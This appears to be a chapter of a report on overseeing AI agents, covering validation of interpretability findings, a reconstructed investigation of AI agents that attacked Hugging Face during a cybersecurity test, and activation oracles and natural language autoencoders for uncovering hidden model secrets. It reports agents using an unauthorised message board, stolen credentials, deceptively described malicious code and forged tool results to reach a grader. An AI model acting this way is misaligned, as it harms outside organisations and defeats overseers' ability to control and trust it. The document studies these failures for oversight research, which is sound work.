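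The next check is whether the behaviour itself changed, not just the feature. The overseer can draw random passages from both groups, hide which group each came from, and have a person or a language model mark those that fit the description. Jiang and colleagues had a model check every text. For simple habits, a keyword count may be enough. In the Diplomacy study, counts of words related to Napoleon rose along with the feature. The overseer can also write new passages that should activate the feature and see whether they do. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a user study of a tool for inspecting features, in which some features had no clear meaning and others behaved in ways that were hard to reproduce with test cases.

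These checks can confirm a correlation but not a cause. Guo and colleagues tested features in Gemma as it completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. If the feature belongs to a reader model, the overseer can't learn why the agent acted by switching it off there. The overseer has to change the agent's prompt, reward or environment instead. Repairs to faulty benchmarks confirmed earlier findings in this way.

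A pattern that passes these checks may still add nothing to what a language model could find by reading the text. To test this, both methods should be given the same transcripts, similar instructions and a similar budget. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts and predicted whether a specific change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone, and the result was similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The tools helped in some cases and misled the predictor in others, so someone who looked only at the successes would have thought they worked.

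The last check is a trial with the people who would use the finding in their work, because a tool can produce accurate clues that its user can't turn into a correct answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when an AI investigator tried to identify hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts. SAEs helped little. The investigator sometimes underused its tools, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from good evidence. People may well make similar mistakes.

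In a trial for transcript oversight, one group of reviewers would get the SAE's findings and another the best text-only findings. Both would work on full transcripts, and the measure would be the number of real problems found per hour. The trial also has to be much larger than the Diplomacy study's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65%, each group must give about

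(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166 answers.

The Diplomacy volunteers took about a minute per question, so properly testing one hypothesis on short extracts would take them five or six hours. Testing it on full transcripts, at two and a half hours each, would take 830 hours. Few overseers could spend that long on every hypothesis, so it makes sense to run the quicker checks first and keep the full trial for findings that would change how reviewers work.

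## Explaining a flagged transcript or an incident

After a monitor or a reader flags a few suspicious cases, somebody has to establish what the agents did and why. Other records can often confirm what an agent did, but its reasons are harder to check. An agent may delete a file because it misread its instructions or because it decided to ignore them, and the developer would need a different remedy in each case.

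### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it broke into a program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

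OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To estimate how much this set left out, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three. OpenAI's more detailed search found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

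For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, so the share of messages whose author is missing is probably below 5%. But the set held only a little over 90% of the activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps.

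The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully forged the results of their own tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such forgeries, though all those found were small tests. Other overseers could use the same check whenever they have two records of the same events.

### Using language models as investigators

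Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person would have needed about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of twelve sweeps, Sol went through every transcript in sections and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript.

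The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first sweep for deception missed the forged tool results, and the later sweep designed to find tampering missed some known cases.

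Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was investigating. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

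Using Sol for the analysis added another risk, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol. METR did not notice Sol lying but is not confident that it would have caught a lie. An investigator could reduce this risk by having another developer's model repeat part of the work.

The timing of actions was easier to verify than an agent's motive, because the investigators had some known times to check against but no comparable record of motive. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test these estimates, they hid the known times one by one and predicted each from the others. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions.

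### What the agents wrote about their motives

The agents' chains of thought suggested that they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about a grader that they believed would read their transcripts. From the outside, the attack might have looked like an attempt to steal the test's answers. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected the grader to reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags would have been accepted anyway.

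To see how common this motive was, the investigators had analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
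| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents received nearly four labels each on average, 367 in total, so the labels don't isolate one cause. When the analysis agent had to choose a main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. The investigators found these two motives hard to separate and had no time to check the labels carefully. The figures are good evidence that the agents were trying to pass their test, but weaker evidence about what they hoped to find. Agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

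Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The search for attempts to alert people found none, and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so.

Some evidence supports taking these chains of thought seriously. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and a sweep for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought found none. Their actions also fit their stated aims, since some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the others learn how the grader worked. But the agents could have had other aims that they did not write down. Some passages are also ambiguous. For example, one agent considered a method that it thought would look less suspicious, but did not say to whom. An analysis agent concluded that the audience was an automated filter, but it could have been a person.

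### Why the investigators had only text

METR describes using text searches, message tracing and classification by language models, but no interpretability methods. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model's weights, nobody can recompute the activations behind a suspicious passage. An open model used to read the transcripts would have had only the text to work from.

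Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded some questions about causes, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed the report to quote only 30 passages from the chains of thought. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

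### Asking a model about another model's activations

If a developer does keep the weights, an investigator can try using an activation oracle, which is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about the original model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). To ask what an agent was trying to do when it wrote a particular command, the investigator runs the transcript up to that point through the agent's model and saves the activations of a few tokens at a middle layer. The investigator then gives the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question in ordinary words.

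After the oracle's second layer, software adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* ÷ |*v*|.

The software scales *v* to the same length as *h* before adding it. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the software shrinks *v* to a twentieth of its size. The oracle then processes the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

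The oracles learned to do this from about a million examples. In some, they answered questions about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the model had been told to use. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations they received. Training took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

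The researchers tested the oracles on models with three kinds of secret. Other researchers had trained 20 of the models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three kinds. One of these methods had the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is".

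In a fourth test, an AI investigator had to work out what kind of harmful advice a model had been retrained to give, such as risky financial tips. The oracle received the difference between the original and retrained models' activations on the same harmless prompt. It did about as well as a specialised tool that needed tuning for each task, and both did slightly better than text-only methods.

These results are the best evidence here that activations can reveal something missing from the text, since the secret word never appeared in the prompt or the reply. However, the oracle named the right word only 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. Each model also had only one narrow secret, while training changes a working agent in many ways at once.

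An oracle can also appear to read a model's thoughts when it is only reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. If an agent writes that it will hide an error, an investigator learns nothing new when the oracle reports an intention to hide an error. To test oracles on information absent from the text, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 fictional people. Given the activations from a prompt containing only a name, the oracles recovered about 14% of the details from the open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained version recovered about 5% from the open models.

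The tools that helped in these tests may not help an investigator who already has a detailed transcript. Similar tools did not improve predictions in *Would this change your answer?*, possibly because the transcripts there already contained most of the useful evidence. The models with secret words, by contrast, had learned to leave the secret word out of their transcripts.

For a long transcript, an investigator also has to decide where to use the oracle. If it wrongly reported concealment for 5% of harmless activations, questioning it about 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false reports. It therefore makes more sense to read the transcript first to find the important decisions, then use the oracle only on those passages.

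### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

An activation oracle needs a question, which may suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed a version of the method in 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how it works. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The description plays the same role as the list of features in an SAE, but it is in ordinary English.

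The reconstructor is a copy of the original model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts the last token's activation into an estimate *ĥ* of the original *h*. Before the main training, both models learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step.

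*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the details for Qwen3-8B, using activations from layer 24. For each activation, the verbalizer writes eight descriptions. Each one earns a reward of

−(average of (*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ)² over all the numbers in the activation),

and training makes the descriptions that score better than the rest of their group more likely. If *h* is (1, 2), a description that leads to (1.1, 1.8) earns −0.025, while one that leads to (0, 0) earns −2.5. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to use the verbalizer's descriptions.

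*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version trained to hide a secret word. The NLAs recovered the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models the NLA had not seen. NLAs detected models that had learned harmful behaviour better than a text-only method did, but not as well as the best specialised tools for comparing models. An NLA also worked on lightly retrained versions of its original model, which matters because developers update their agents often. Its accuracy fell noticeably only for the largest one.

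The reward can make an NLA seem more trustworthy than it is, because it measures whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description, not whether the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer adds "in Berlin" whenever an activation represents uncertainty, and the reconstructor learns to read the phrase as a sign of uncertainty. The reconstruction improves, even though the agent's task has nothing to do with Berlin.

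*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) produced this kind of private code by training verbalizers and reconstructors together in an artificial setting where the true facts were known. The pairs consistently came to rely on false statements. The share of statements that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true, and two natural changes to the training did not fix this. A description can also succeed if it gets the general subject right but the details wrong.

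*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar results from other researchers. In one study, descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In another, publicly released NLAs largely summarised their input, and their descriptions relied heavily on invented quotations. An investigator could easily mistake such a quotation for something the agent had read or written.

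*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, as standard training went on, descriptions of a model's activations became more useful for predicting what the model would do but contained more unsupported details. The paper proposes a reward based on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. On three families of models, training with this reward kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

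### Telling a true explanation from an invented one

An explanation of an agent's motive can be false because the agent's chain of thought leaves something out, the analysis model misread the transcript, or a tool invented a detail. A false explanation can be as fluent as a true one, so an investigator has to test its implications.

A natural first test is to put the same question to the tool about activations from similar but harmless transcripts. If an oracle reports concealment there too, its report about the flagged agent means little. The effect on the investigator's confidence follows from Bayes' rule:

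new odds = old odds × (rate of the report when it is true ÷ rate of the report when it is false).

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent was hiding a mistake, or odds of 0.25. If an oracle reports concealment in 60% of true cases and 30% of harmless ones, its report doubles the odds to 0.5, for a probability of 33%. If it did so in only 3% of harmless cases, the report would raise the odds twentyfold to 5, for a probability of 83%. Measuring these rates requires cases where the motive is already known, such as models that researchers trained to keep a secret. Asking the oracle the same question several times can't replace those measurements, because it may repeat the same error.

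The investigator should also give the transcript to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question. If it gives the same answer, the oracle's answer may be true but adds little independent support. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes this kind of control in one test, where the task is to identify an essay writer's native language, out of nine, from Qwen3-8B's activations as it read the essay. The researchers also gave Qwen3-8B the essay and asked it for the language in 32 different wordings, to check whether it could name the language when asked directly.

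With an NLA, the investigator can test a description one claim at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reverses individual claims and measures the effect on the reconstruction. If changing "the agent expects an inspection" to "the agent expects no inspection" makes no difference, a good reconstruction is no evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction gets worse, the reconstructor was using the claim, but the claim could still be part of a private code. The investigator therefore also has to check whether the transcript and other records support it.

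When an agent has tampered with its tools, investigators need records other than the transcript and the model's activations. In the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents themselves received the forged results. Activations recomputed from those transcripts would show how the model processed the forged text, and perhaps that it expected a forgery, but not what had happened on the machine.

The most direct test of a motive is to change the supposed cause and run the agent again. If the Hugging Face agents attacked because they expected a grader to reject their flags, telling them truthfully that no such check existed should have stopped many of them. An investigator could restart agents in a closed copy of the environment, from just before they joined the attack, and tell only half of them that there was no check. If 16 of 20 uninformed agents joined but only 3 of 20 informed ones did, that would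 strongly support the explanation. If about 16 joined in both groups, the explanation would probably be wrong, however often the agents had mentioned the grader.

Investigators can run this test without an oracle or an NLA, although either could suggest which belief to change. The test shows what the behaviour depends on in general, but it can't prove what one agent had in mind during the original run. The agents might also behave differently if they noticed that the environment was a copy. For the test to be possible later, a developer has to preserve the model, the transcripts and enough of the environment to restart the run, and give investigators secure access to them.
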